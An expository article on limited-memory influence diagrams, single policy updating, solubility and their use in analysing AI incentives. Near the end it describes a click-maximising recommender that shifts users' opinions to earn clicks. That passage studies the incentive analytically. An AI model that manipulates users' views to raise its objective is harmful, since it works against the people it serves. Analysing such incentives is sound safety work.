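# Lauritzen and Nilsson's limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) and their use in AI safety

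## Decision problems with limited memory and how a LIMID describes them

A limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID, is a graph of a decision problem that shows exactly what the decision maker knows at each choice. It suits problems in which someone makes several choices over time and, at the later ones, no longer remembers everything they saw or did earlier. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced LIMIDs in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). The paper also gave a method for finding good strategies in such problems and a graphical test for information that a decision maker can ignore. Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford later applied parts of this theory to AI safety, using causal influence diagrams, whose arrows represent cause and effect.

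### Influence diagrams and no forgetting

An influence diagram is a directed graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and the things the decision maker values. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced the idea in the mid-1970s. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) describes it as a replacement for decision trees, which were awkward to handle. A decision tree soon becomes too large to draw because it has a separate branch for every way events can unfold, whereas an influence diagram has one node for each variable.

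Traditional influence diagrams assume no forgetting, meaning that at every decision the decision maker still knows everything he or she observed or chose earlier. This is often reasonable for one careful person with a notebook, but it can make the plan very large. A full plan has to prescribe a choice for every possible history, and each new observation or choice multiplies the number of histories.

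Jensen and Nielsen (2013), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, give an example with four decisions and eight observed variables. By the last decision the history consists of 11 variables. If each has ten possible values, the rule for that decision needs an entry for each of 10<sup>11</sup> histories. The difficulty arises at the first decision, because judging an early choice requires knowing how one would act in every situation that might follow. Jensen and Nielsen call this "the curse of knowing that you shall not forget". A person who has reached the last decision knows which history happened and can work out the best choice for that one case. If the decision maker remembers only one decision back, the last rule depends on five variables and needs 100,000 entries.

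### Nodes and arrows in a LIMID

A LIMID has three kinds of node, and it must have no directed cycles. Chance nodes, which appear as circles, are random variables. Decision nodes, which appear as squares, are choices. Value nodes, which appear as diamonds, are pieces of the decision maker's utility, and the total utility is their sum. A node with an arrow into another node is its parent, and the meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it enters:

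- An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities of that variable can depend on the parent.
- An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the parent's value when choosing and may act on it.
- An arrow into a value node means that this piece of the utility depends on the parent. Value nodes have no outgoing arrows.

LIMIDs differ from traditional influence diagrams in two ways. First, a traditional diagram puts all the decisions in a single sequence, whereas a LIMID orders two decisions only if a directed path leads from one to the other, in which case the decision at the start of the path comes first. Second, the parents of a decision in a LIMID are exactly the variables that the decision maker knows and takes into account when making it. In a traditional diagram, the reader has to add the remembered variables mentally, and authors vary somewhat in how they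 draw them.

This makes LIMIDs more general than traditional influence diagrams. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) explains that you can turn a traditional diagram into a LIMID by adding arrows into each decision from every earlier decision and from everything known at those earlier decisions. These arrows represent what the decision maker remembers, so leaving some out describes a decision maker who forgets.

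Lauritzen and Nilsson acknowledged that Nevin Zhang, Runping Qi and David Poole had already studied very similar diagrams, called decision networks, in a 1993 technical report and then in *A computational theory of decision networks* (1994). Zhang, Qi and Poole dropped the requirement that decisions follow a single sequence, the assumption of no forgetting and the older requirement of a single value node. In their running example, an oil company's headquarters decides whether to test the ground and whether to drill, and separate departments later decide how to sell the oil and the gas. The order in which the two departments decide doesn't need to be specified. The oil department also doesn't need the seismic test result, because by then it can see how much oil came up and how good it is.

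A missing arrow into a decision can therefore mean either that the decision maker lacks the information or that they have it and don't use it. Zhang and colleagues wanted an arrow to mean that the information is both available and used. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of missing arrow, but the practical advice may differ. Unlike someone who has forgotten the information, a decision maker who left it out only to make planning easier can restore it when it is time to decide. Jensen and Nielsen therefore recommend building a new LIMID at each new decision.

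Besides forgetful individuals, Lauritzen and Nilsson had in mind teams whose members share a goal but cannot tell each other everything. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, treat such a team as a single individual with imperfect recall. A third intended use was partially observed Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which a hidden state changes from step to step, partly by chance and partly in response to actions, and the decision maker sees only imperfect signs of it. Exact methods for POMDPs quickly become impractical as the number of steps grows, so limiting memory is a natural way to keep these problems manageable.

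### Policies, strategies and expected utility

A policy for a decision assigns a choice, or a probability for each possible choice, to each combination of values of the decision's parents. A policy is pure if it never randomizes. A strategy consists of one policy for each decision in the diagram, and it is pure if all its policies are.

Before anyone picks a strategy, a LIMID does not determine how likely anything is, because some of the probabilities depend on decisions. A strategy fills that gap. Write Γ for the set of chance nodes, Δ for the set of decision nodes and pa(*n*) for the parents of node *n*. Let *p<sub>r</sub>* be the probabilities at chance node *r*, and δ<sub>*d*</sub> the policy at decision *d*. An outcome *x* gives a value to every chance node and every decision node. Under strategy *q* its probability is

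$$f_q(x)=\prod_{r\in\Gamma}p_r(x_r\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(r)})\;\prod_{d\in\Delta}\delta_d(x_d\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(d)}).$$

In words: multiply the chance probabilities along the outcome by the probabilities with which the policies make the choices in it. The expected utility of the strategy is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times total utility:

$$\mathrm{EU}(q)=\sum_x f_q(x)\,U(x),\qquad U(x)=\sum_u U_u(x_{\mathrm{pa}(u)}),$$

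where *u* runs over the value nodes. Solving the problem means finding a strategy for which this number is as high as possible. In a general LIMID that can be prohibitively hard, which is why Lauritzen and Nilsson proposed single policy updating, a procedure that improves one policy at a time.

### The pig breeder

Lauritzen and Nilsson illustrate this with a fictitious story about a pig breeder, which Erik Jørgensen of the Danish research centre at Foulum adapted to have "some resemblance with reality". Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) still cite the pig farm as a typical POMDP-type problem in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*.

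A breeder raises a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig sells for 1000 Danish kroner on average as a breeding animal, but a pig with a certain disease has to be sold for slaughter, for 300. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and may then give it an injection, which costs 100 kroner. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and negative for 90% of healthy ones.

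The pig has a 0.10 chance of being ill at the first visit. From one month to the next, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.20, or 0.10 after an injection. An ill pig is still ill the next month with probability 0.90, or 0.50 after an injection. The drug helps prevent and cure the disease, but not reliably.

The diagram has a chance node for the pig's health in each month (*h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>), a chance node for each test result (*t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>3</sub>) and a decision node for each possible injection (*d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>3</sub>). Three value nodes hold the injection costs, and a fourth, *u*<sub>4</sub>, holds the sale price. In each of the first three months, health has an arrow into the test result, and both health and the injection decision have arrows into the next month's health.

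The story has two versions, whose diagrams differ only in the arrows into the decisions. With full memory, the breeder keeps records and knows all earlier test results and treatments. With limited memory, the breeder keeps no records for individual pigs and knows only the current test result and the pig's age. Because the breeder knows the age, the policy can differ from month to month. The same limited-memory diagram would also describe a different vet making the decision each month without access to colleagues' notes.

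The simplest strategy is never to treat. The chance that the pig is ill then develops as follows:

- Month 1: 0.10
- Month 2: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.27
- Month 3: 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.20 = 0.389
- Month 4: 0.389 × 0.90 + 0.611 × 0.20 ≈ 0.472

There are no injections to pay for, so the expected utility is the expected price, which is 0.472 × 300 + 0.528 × 1000, or about 669 kroner.

The same method works for a breeder who treats exactly when the current test is positive. An ill pig gets the injection with probability 0.80, so it stays ill with probability 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.58. A healthy pig gets the injection with probability 0.10, so it falls ill with probability 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.19. These two numbers give the last row of the table.

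| Strategy | Chance of disease, months 1 to 4 | Expected price | Expected injection cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.10, 0.27, 0.389, 0.472 | 669 | 0 | 669 |
| Always treat | 0.10, 0.14, 0.156, 0.162 | 886 | 300 | 586 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 0.10, 0.229, 0.279, 0.299 | 791 | 73 | 718 |

Treating every pig every month keeps most of them healthy but costs more than it earns. Following the test is worth 49 kroner more than doing nothing.

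This month-by-month arithmetic is a shortcut for the formula above, which sums over 1,024 outcomes because the diagram has ten chance and decision nodes with two values each. The shortcut works because the breeder has no memory, so treatment depends only on the current test and the chance of disease next month depends only on the pig's health this month. With full memory, the calculation also has to keep track of past tests and treatments.

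Memory also multiplies the number of strategies. Without records, each decision has two possible observations and two choices, so there are four pure policies. Three decisions give 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 pure strategies, few enough to check one by one. With records, there are 2 possible histories at the first decision, 8 at the second and 32 at the third, so the number of pure strategies is 2<sup>2+8+32</sup> = 2<sup>42</sup>, or about 4.4 trillion. Many of these differ only in what they prescribe for histories that cannot occur under them, such as those that include a treatment the breeder would never have given. Removing these duplicates leaves 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384. With twelve monthly decisions, the last policy alone would have to cover more than eight million histories.

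### d-separation

Much of what Lauritzen and Nilsson proved depends on knowing when one variable carries no information about another. Judea Pearl's test for this, d-separation, needs only the graph, not the probabilities. It checks whether the variables already known block every trail between the two, where a trail is a route that can follow arrows in either direction. A small network used by Zhang and colleagues contains all three patterns that matter for this test. A fire or someone tampering with the equipment can set off an alarm, a fire also causes smoke, and the alarm makes people leave the building.

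- **Chain** (fire → alarm → people leaving). A fire makes it more likely that people leave, but once one knows whether the alarm rang, news of a fire adds nothing. Knowing the middle node blocks the trail.
- **Fork** (smoke ← fire → alarm). Smoke makes an alarm more likely, but not if one already knows whether there is a fire. Here too, knowing the middle node blocks the trail.
- **Collider** (fire → alarm ← tampering). Fire and tampering have nothing to do with each other until one hears the alarm. After that, evidence of tampering makes a fire less likely, because it explains the noise. This trail is blocked while the middle node is unknown, and knowing the middle node opens it. Seeing people leave also opens it, since that is a sign of the alarm.

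Colliders mislead people more often than any other pattern. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives an example from early COVID-19 research. Healthcare workers and severely ill people were both especially likely to get a test, so among people with test data, working in healthcare seemed to protect against severe illness.

A set *S* of known variables blocks a trail of any length if the trail passes through a member of *S* that is not a collider on that trail, or through a collider that is not in *S* and has no descendants in *S*. (A node's descendants are the nodes one can reach from it by following arrows forwards.) If *S* blocks every trail between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are then independent given *S*, whatever the probabilities in the diagram. The converse does not hold, because particular probabilities can make two variables independent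 given *S* even when a trail between them is open.

The pigs show the difference between an open and a blocked trail. Suppose the breeder did not treat in the first month and the second test is positive. The trail *t*<sub>1</sub> ← *h*<sub>1</sub> → *h*<sub>2</sub> → *h*<sub>3</sub> → *h*<sub>4</sub> → *u*<sub>4</sub> runs from the first test to the sale price. It is open because neither the second test nor the second treatment decision lies on it, so the first test still matters. With the numbers above, the pig is now ill with probability 0.90 if the first test was positive and 0.69 if it was negative. A breeder without records cannot distinguish these cases and has to use 0.75 for both. If the breeder could see the pig's true health in the second month, *h*<sub>2</sub> would block the trail, and the first test result would be of no further use.

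## Single policy updating and when it finds the best strategy

The breeder without records has only 64 pure strategies, but each extra month multiplies that number by four, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical. Single policy updating splits the task into much smaller problems. It starts from some strategy, holds every policy but one fixed, and replaces that one with whichever policy gives the highest expected utility. Then it moves on to the next decision. One round through all the decisions is a cycle, and the procedure stops when a full cycle doesn't increase expected utility.

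Single policy updating can start from any strategy, including the breeder's current habits. Lauritzen and Nilsson recommend a random one, and their example uses the uniform strategy, which picks every option with equal probability whatever the decision maker observes.

### Updating one policy

Suppose the policy for decision *d* is due for replacement. Write fa(*d*), the family of *d*, for the decision together with its parents. For each observation, the best choice at *d* is the one that maximises

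$$c(x_d,x_{\mathrm{pa}(d)})=\sum_{x_{V\setminus \mathrm{fa}(d)}}\;\prod_{r\in\Gamma}p_r(x_r\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(r)})\prod_{e\in\Delta\setminus\{d\}}\delta_e(x_e\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(e)})\;U(x),$$

where *V* is the set of all chance and decision nodes. In words: take every outcome that fits this observation and this choice, weight its utility by the chance probabilities and the other policies, and add up. The policy for *d* itself does not appear in the sum. Lauritzen and Nilsson compute *c* in five steps:

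1. **Retract** the old policy for *d*, so that it no longer affects the calculation.
2. **Collect** what the rest of the diagram implies for a small group of variables that includes the family of *d*.
3. **Marginalise**, which means summing out every variable in that group except *d* and its parents. This leaves one table of probabilities and one of expected utilities.
4. **Contract** the two tables into one by multiplying them entry by entry. The result is *c*.
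5. **Optimise** by picking, for each observation, the choice with the largest entry. These choices form the new policy.

Most of the computation happens in the collecting step, which uses a junction tree, a tree of overlapping groups of variables. The algorithm passes a summary from each group to its neighbour, so it never has to sum over whole outcomes. For the breeder without records, no group needs more than three variables, however many months the story lasts. With full memory, one group has to contain every test and every treatment, so it grows each month. Between updates, the algorithm only has to refresh the summaries on the path from the group for the decision just updated to the group for the next one.

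Single policy updating eventually stops. Expected utility never falls, because keeping the old policy is always an option. At least one of the best replacements is always a pure policy, so the procedure can use only pure policies, and a diagram has finitely many pure strategies. Every cycle before the last raises expected utility, so no strategy can repeat. The final strategy is a local maximum strategy, meaning that changing any single policy would not improve it.

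### The pig breeder's strategy

Lauritzen and Nilsson first give the breeder who keeps no records the uniform strategy, in which a coin toss decides every injection. This earns 644 kroner, less than never treating. They then begin updating with the last month's policy.

In the third month, an injection lowers the chance of illness at the sale by 0.40 for an ill pig and by 0.10 for a healthy one. A healthy pig sells for 700 kroner more, so if the pig is ill with probability *p*, the injection adds 700 × (0.10 + 0.30*p*) = 70 + 210*p* kroner to the expected price. The injection costs 100 kroner, so it is worth giving when *p* is above 1/7. After two months of random treatment, *p* is 0.74 if the third test is positive and 0.07 if it is negative. The injection then adds 225 kroner after a positive test and 85 kroner after a negative one, so the best policy is to treat exactly when the test is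 positive.

Given that policy, a pig healthy at the start of the third month is worth 343 kroner more than an ill one. In the second month, a positive test means that the pig is ill with probability 0.67. An injection then adds about 104 kroner to the pig's expected value, slightly more than it costs, so the best policy is again to follow the test.

In the first month a healthy pig is worth only 204 kroner more than an ill one, because a pig cured so early has plenty of time to fall ill again. Even if the breeder were certain that the pig was ill, an injection would gain only 0.40 × 204, or about 82 kroner. This is less than the injection costs, so the best policy that month is never to treat.

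| Policy updated | New policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform strategy) | | 644 |
| Month 3 | Treat if the test is positive | 667 |
| Month 2 | Treat if the test is positive | 690 |
| Month 1 | Never treat | 727 |

A second cycle changes nothing, so the procedure stops at 727 kroner, 9 more than following the test in all three months. Lauritzen and Nilsson also evaluated the pure strategies directly and found that 727 is the global maximum for a breeder without records.

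Full memory adds very little, since the best strategy with records earns 729. It too leaves the pig untreated in the first month, and in the second it calls for an injection only if both tests so far were positive. Lauritzen and Nilsson say that it treats the pig in the third month if the third test is positive or if the first two both were. This seems to be a mistake, because that rule earns only 726 with the paper's own numbers. Treating in the third month whenever the second or third test is positive earns the full 729. Records help because they let the breeder leave a pig that may be ill alone in the second month and inject it just before the sale, when an injection gives the most benefit for its price.

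### Stopping short of the best strategy

The pig example ends well, but a local maximum can be worse than the global one. Take two choices, A and B, made without sight of each other, with these utilities:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0** | 9 | 5 |
| **A = 1** | 0 | 10 |

The uniform strategy earns the average, 6. Suppose A is updated first. While B is still random, A = 0 earns 7 on average and A = 1 earns 5, so A becomes 0. Now B = 0 earns 9 and B = 1 earns 5, so B becomes 0 as well. The procedure stops at 9 because changing A alone would lower the payoff to 0 and changing B alone would lower it to 5. Only changing both together would raise it to 10. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) uses a similar pair of choices to show how missing information gives a problem several local optima.

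Updating B first would have found the best strategy here. Against a random A, B = 1 has an expected utility of 7.5 and B = 0 has 4.5, so B becomes 1, and then A becomes 1 too. But if the 5 and the 0 are swapped, updating B first ends at 9, while updating A first reaches 10. The graph is the same in both cases, so the graph alone doesn't determine which order finds the best strategy.

A local maximum strategy is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each decision belongs to a separate player and all players receive the same utility, because no player can gain by changing policy alone. Both (0,0) and (1,1) are equilibria in the example. Lee (2020), in *Submodel Decomposition for Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, applies the same idea to one forgetful person, whose earlier and later selves are the players. For teams, Detwarasiti and Shachter extend the test from single decisions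 to sets of decisions. The strategy (0,0) passes if only one member can change policy at a time, but fails if A and B can change together.

### Soluble diagrams

Now suppose B sees A before choosing, and we update B first, again starting from the uniform strategy. B's best reply is 0 when A is 0, which earns 9, and 1 when A is 1, which earns 10. B therefore copies A, which is the best policy for B whatever A's policy is. Updating A then compares 9 with 10 and chooses 1, so one pass reaches the global maximum.

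Lauritzen and Nilsson turned this into a condition on the graph. A decision *d* is extremal if its family d-separates the value nodes that *d* can affect from all the other decisions and their parents. In symbols,

$$(\Upsilon\cap\mathrm{de}(d))\;\perp\;\mathrm{fa}(\Delta\setminus\{d\})\;\mid\;\mathrm{fa}(d),$$

where Υ is the set of value nodes and de(*d*) the set of descendants of *d*. When B sees A, the family of B contains A, so there is nothing left for A to reveal and B is extremal. When B does not see A, the arrow from A to the utility is an open trail and B is not extremal.

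An extremal decision has an optimum policy, which is a best reply to every possible combination of the other policies. This is because the other policies can matter only through what the other decision makers observe and choose. If *d* is extremal, those observations and choices give no further information about the utility that *d* can affect, once we know what the decision maker at *d* observes and does. Other policies may still change how often each observation at *d* occurs, but they don't change which choice is best for a given observation.

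Once an extremal decision has its optimum policy, we can treat it as a chance node whose probabilities come from that policy. This may make another decision extremal. An exact solution ordering is an ordering *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*k*</sub> of the decisions in which each decision is extremal once all later ones have become chance nodes. A diagram is soluble if it has such an ordering. For a soluble diagram, single policy updating needs only one pass, from *d*<sub>*k*</sub> back to *d*<sub>1</sub>, because each policy it finds is optimal whatever policies the remaining decisions receive.

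The pass has to start from a strategy that gives every option some probability, such as the uniform strategy. Suppose B sees A, but the procedure updates A first and sets it to 0. A = 1 then never occurs, so any choice for B in that case looks equally good. If B's policy is to choose 0 when A = 1, switching A to 1 appears to yield nothing, and the procedure stops at 9 even though the diagram is soluble. Lauritzen and Nilsson noted that two results in the earlier paper are inaccurate because Zhang and colleagues overlooked this possibility.

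Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that every diagram with no forgetting is soluble. Whoever makes the last decision knows everything that anyone observed or chose earlier, so that decision's family contains the families of all the other decisions, which makes it extremal. After it becomes a chance node, the same argument applies to the decision before it, and so on back to the first. For such diagrams, single policy updating amounts to the familiar method of planning backwards from the end.

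A diagram can also be soluble when the decision maker forgets. The breeder's diagram, for example, would be soluble even without records if the breeder could see the pig's true health each month. Because solubility covers more cases than no forgetting, the AI safety paper *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) assumes solubility instead. Removing observations that a decision maker can ignore sometimes makes an insoluble diagram soluble.

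The original diagram for the breeder without records is not soluble, because knowing the current test result in the third month does not block the trail from the second treatment through the pig's health to the sale price. Single policy updating still found the global maximum, but the graph alone did not guarantee that it would.

*Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Nilsson and Höhle, 2005) suggests updating the latest decision first in insoluble diagrams. Nilsson and Höhle argue that an insoluble diagram is usually a soluble one with some arrows removed, and that this order would have been right for the soluble one. They also propose two other searches. One always makes the single update that brings the largest gain. The other is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse policy to escape a local maximum. In the example with A and B, simulated annealing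 could move from 9 down to 5 and then up to 10.

### Bounding the possible loss

Solubility also helps to judge a strategy for an insoluble diagram. One can add information until the diagram becomes soluble and then solve that easier problem. A decision maker can always ignore extra information, so the best strategy in the new diagram is at least as good as the best one in the original.

Lauritzen and Nilsson do this for the pigs by letting the breeder learn, at each visit after the first, the pig's true health at the previous visit, along with the previous test result and treatment. A real breeder could not know the true health, but the assumption makes the diagram soluble, and its best strategy earns 732 kroner. This is enough to show that 727 is within 5 kroner of the best for the original problem, without evaluating all its strategies.

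The full-memory version gives an even tighter limit, 729, but becomes impractical as the number of months grows. In the modified diagram, the previous month's health and treatment make everything before them irrelevant, including that month's test, so the policy for the final decision needs only eight entries however many months have passed.

A bound of this kind can also speed up an exact search. Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, apply it to a robot navigating a maze by sensing nearby walls. Several places in the maze look alike to the sensors. Solving the easier problem in which the robot knows its exact position gives an upper limit on the expected reward from each branch of the search. If that limit is no higher than the expected reward of a strategy already found, the search can skip that branch.

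### How hard the general problem is

Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2012) proved in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* that finding the global maximum is NP-hard even for diagrams with a very simple structure. A method that solved every case quickly would therefore also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Mauá and colleagues showed that deciding whether some strategy beats a given target is as hard as the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. This holds even when no variable has more than three values and the graph has at most one trail between any two nodes. In such diagrams, it is easy to calculate how well any given strategy does. Their proof uses a game with an urn that holds at most two balls. Each player in turn adds or removes a ball, without knowing what is in the urn or what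 the others did. Adding to a full urn has no effect, and trying to remove a ball from an empty urn puts two in. The players win if the urn is empty at the end. In the proof, chance also affects how the urn changes.

If variables can have any number of values, no fast method can guarantee even a strategy within a fixed factor of the best, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. A fast method can give this guarantee if the number of values is limited and the graph is close to a tree.

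These results concern the worst case, and many individual problems can still be solved exactly. The exact solver by Mauá and colleagues builds strategies piece by piece and discards any partial strategy if another is at least as good in every respect. They compared it with an older solver on 1,620 randomly generated diagrams, allowing 12 hours for each. The new solver handled problems with up to 150 variables and 10<sup>64</sup> strategies, whereas the older one handled at most 10<sup>25</sup> strategies. Adding variables caused little difficulty, but larger policies made problems harder to solve. Neither program solved any diagram in the test group with the largest policies, where a decision and its parents could have up to 64 combinations of values.

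Terho and colleagues (2026) present a newer exact method that translates the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which powerful commercial software exists. Earlier translations of this kind could need a variable for every complete outcome. Theirs needs one only for each combination of decisions and observed chance variables, because a policy cannot depend on unobserved events.

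Terho and colleagues tested the new method on a turbine maintenance problem, dividing measurements such as the turbine's condition into a few levels. With four levels, the new method solved all 50 test cases in 49 seconds on average, while the best earlier translation solved only 10 of them within an hour. With six levels, the new method again solved all 50, in about 19 minutes on average, and the earlier translation ran out of memory. The new method's time still grows exponentially. In an oil-drilling problem, it handled a choice of seven geological tests but ran out of memory at eight. For problems that repeat the same pattern each period, such as the pig problem, the earlier translation works very well.

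Local methods remain useful for larger problems, and the commercial program Hugin still uses single policy updating by default. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several local methods with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can guarantee a global maximum, on 61 problems written out as decision trees. Some of these problems fall outside the LIMID framework because the decision maker may not know whether they have faced the same choice before.

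Gurobi finished only on the smaller trees, with at most 20,000 nodes for most types of problem and 100,000 for one type. The local methods handled trees of several million nodes. In the cases that Tewolde and colleagues report in detail, the local methods found an optimal strategy whenever Gurobi finished and so established the optimum. But on one random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a strategy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while the best local methods typically ended at 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all their local methods end up arbitrarily far below the best strategy.

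## From ignorable observations to the incentives of an AI system

A policy gets larger with each observation it has to cover, so it helps to remove useless observations before searching for a strategy. Lauritzen and Nilsson's graphical test finds them.

### Observations that a decision maker can ignore

An observation *a* at decision *d* is nonrequisite if *d* and its other observations d-separate *a* from every value node that *d* can affect:

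$$(\Upsilon\cap\mathrm{de}(d))\;\perp\;a\;\mid\;\mathrm{fa}(d)\setminus\{a\}.$$

All other observations are requisite. Suppose the pig breeder could see both the test result and the pig's true health in the third month. Knowing the pig's health blocks the trail from the test to the sale price, so the test is nonrequisite. An injection that month is worth its cost for an ill pig but not for a healthy one, so the breeder should inject ill pigs and no others, whatever the test shows.

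Ignoring a nonrequisite observation never lowers the best attainable expected utility. Such an observation carries no information about the value nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. It may carry information about other value nodes, but the decision cannot affect those. The same choice is therefore best for every value of the observation, whatever the policies for the other decisions are.

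Removing one arrow can make another nonrequisite. Suppose an assistant reads the pig's test and makes a recommendation to the vet, who sees both. The recommendation is nonrequisite for the vet because it adds no information beyond the test. The test is at first requisite for the assistant because the recommendation could influence the vet. Once we remove the arrow from the recommendation to the vet, the assistant can no longer affect the outcome, so the arrow from the test to the assistant becomes nonrequisite too.

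Removing nonrequisite arrows one at a time until only requisite ones remain gives the minimal reduction. Lauritzen and Nilsson proved that each diagram has only one minimal reduction, whatever the order of removal, because a nonrequisite arrow stays nonrequisite when other nonrequisite arrows are removed.

If two thermometers always agree, either one is redundant while the other remains, but dropping both loses information about the temperature. When the temperature affects both thermometers and the utility, the graphical test drops neither, because an open trail leads from each thermometer to the utility, making both requisite.

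### From advice to prediction

Lauritzen and Nilsson tested for ignorable observations to save computation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the same test to study an AI system's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a theory of four related concepts.

In these papers, the decision node represents the output of an AI system, and the utility nodes represent the objective its developers train it on. If training works well enough, the system follows an optimal policy, so facts about optimal policies can be used to predict its behavior. The 2021 theory covers diagrams with one decision, which is enough for a system that makes a single prediction or chooses its whole plan of action at the start.

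Because the arrows in a causal influence diagram (CID) represent cause and effect, changing a variable from outside can affect only its descendants.

Some of the new concepts also concern what would have happened if a variable had been different, and probabilities alone don't settle that. For example, the pig test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones, but these percentages don't determine whether an ill pig that tested positive would also have tested positive had it been healthy. Suppose the result depends on a random whole number from 1 to 10, and an ill pig tests positive if the number is 8 or less. A healthy pig might test positive only on a 1 or only on a 10, and both rules fit the percentages. The probability that an ill pig that tested positive would also have done so if healthy is 1/8 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

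A structural causal influence model (SCIM) gives every variable except the decision a function that computes its value from its parents and an independent random term. The policy supplies the function for the decision. To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps all the random terms as they were, changes one variable and recomputes its descendants.

### Four concepts and their graphical criteria

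A graph admits an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities on that graph produces it. For a single decision, the criteria are:

| Concept | Question about a variable *X* | The graph admits it if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would observing *X* before deciding raise the best attainable expected utility? | *X* is requisite once we add an arrow from *X* to the decision |
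| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy change its choice under some change to *X*? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to the decision |
| Value of control | Would being able to set *X* raise the best attainable expected utility? | The minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision's influence on *X* matter for the utility it obtains? | The graph has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node |

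Value of information applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect, because an arrow from an effect back to its cause would create a cycle. Lauritzen and Nilsson's theorem already implied that nonrequisite variables have no value of information, so the criterion is sound. Everitt and colleagues proved that, with one decision, every requisite variable is useful under at least one choice of probabilities. The criterion is therefore also complete in this case, meaning that no test based on the graph alone could rule out more variables.

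*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, which extends the result to several decisions, illustrates the idea with a guessing game. An agent gets a utility of 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin flip and 0 otherwise. It can always get 1 if it sees the coin, but no policy has an expected utility above 0.5 if it doesn't, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

A completeness proof has to construct such a game for every graph in which the variable is requisite, even when the open trail passes through colliders. Suppose the agent must match the second of two coins, and it sees the first coin and a signal showing whether the two agree. Together, these reveal the second coin, but the signal alone is useless, so seeing the first coin is again worth 0.5. Longer trails need more coins and more signals.

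The proof needs such a game because information about the utility isn't always useful for the decision. If an agent learns that it will receive a bonus whatever it does, its expected utility rises but its choice doesn't change. Everitt and colleagues point out that Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this step when they attempted a completeness proof in 1999.

### Predicting grades

Everitt and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs, and its objective is accuracy. In this invented example, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the quality of their education, which influences their grade, but gender influences none of these.

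Gender is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction has no arrow from gender to the prediction. The school is requisite, which leaves a directed path from race through the school to the prediction. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. When the incentive is present, every optimal predictor would give some applicants a different prediction if their race, and with it their school, had been different. This violates counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute would not change the decision.

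Such an influence may or may not be unjust. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, mention the objection that it may be acceptable when it operates through a reasonable basis for the decision. Some response incentives are desirable, such as one that makes an AI system respond to its shutdown button.

Hiding the school from the model removes the path from race to the prediction, and with it the response incentive. But race now admits value of information, which it did not before. To see why, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other attend the better of two schools. Students from the better school pass with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The model predicts who will pass.

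| What the model sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| School | 75% |
| School and race | 75% |
| Neither | 50% |
| Race | 65% |

Race adds nothing to the model's accuracy when the school is an input, but improves it by 15 percentage points when the school is hidden. A model with access to race, or to an unexpected stand-in for it such as a postcode, would then have an incentive to use it. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking value of information to catch such problems early. Hiding the school also lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%. The graph alone does not show the size of this or any other effect.

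The example also shows why the arrows have to be causal. If we reversed the arrow from race to the school, the diagram could still produce the same probabilities, and the values of information would not change. But no directed path would lead from race to the prediction, so the diagram would wrongly show no response incentive.

### Recommending content

Another of their examples is an algorithm that chooses social media posts to maximise clicks, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence those opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions.

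Every variable here has a directed path to clicks, so every variable admits value of control. Sometimes the path runs through the decision, as when a more accurate model of the user would help the algorithm choose better posts. The criterion uses the minimal reduction because improving an observation would gain nothing if an optimal policy can ignore it.

A variable can have value of information without having value of control. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a system that uses a step counter to recommend how many calories a user should eat. Seeing that the user's gym clothes are dirty would help the system estimate physical activity, but making the clothes dirty would not improve the user's fitness.

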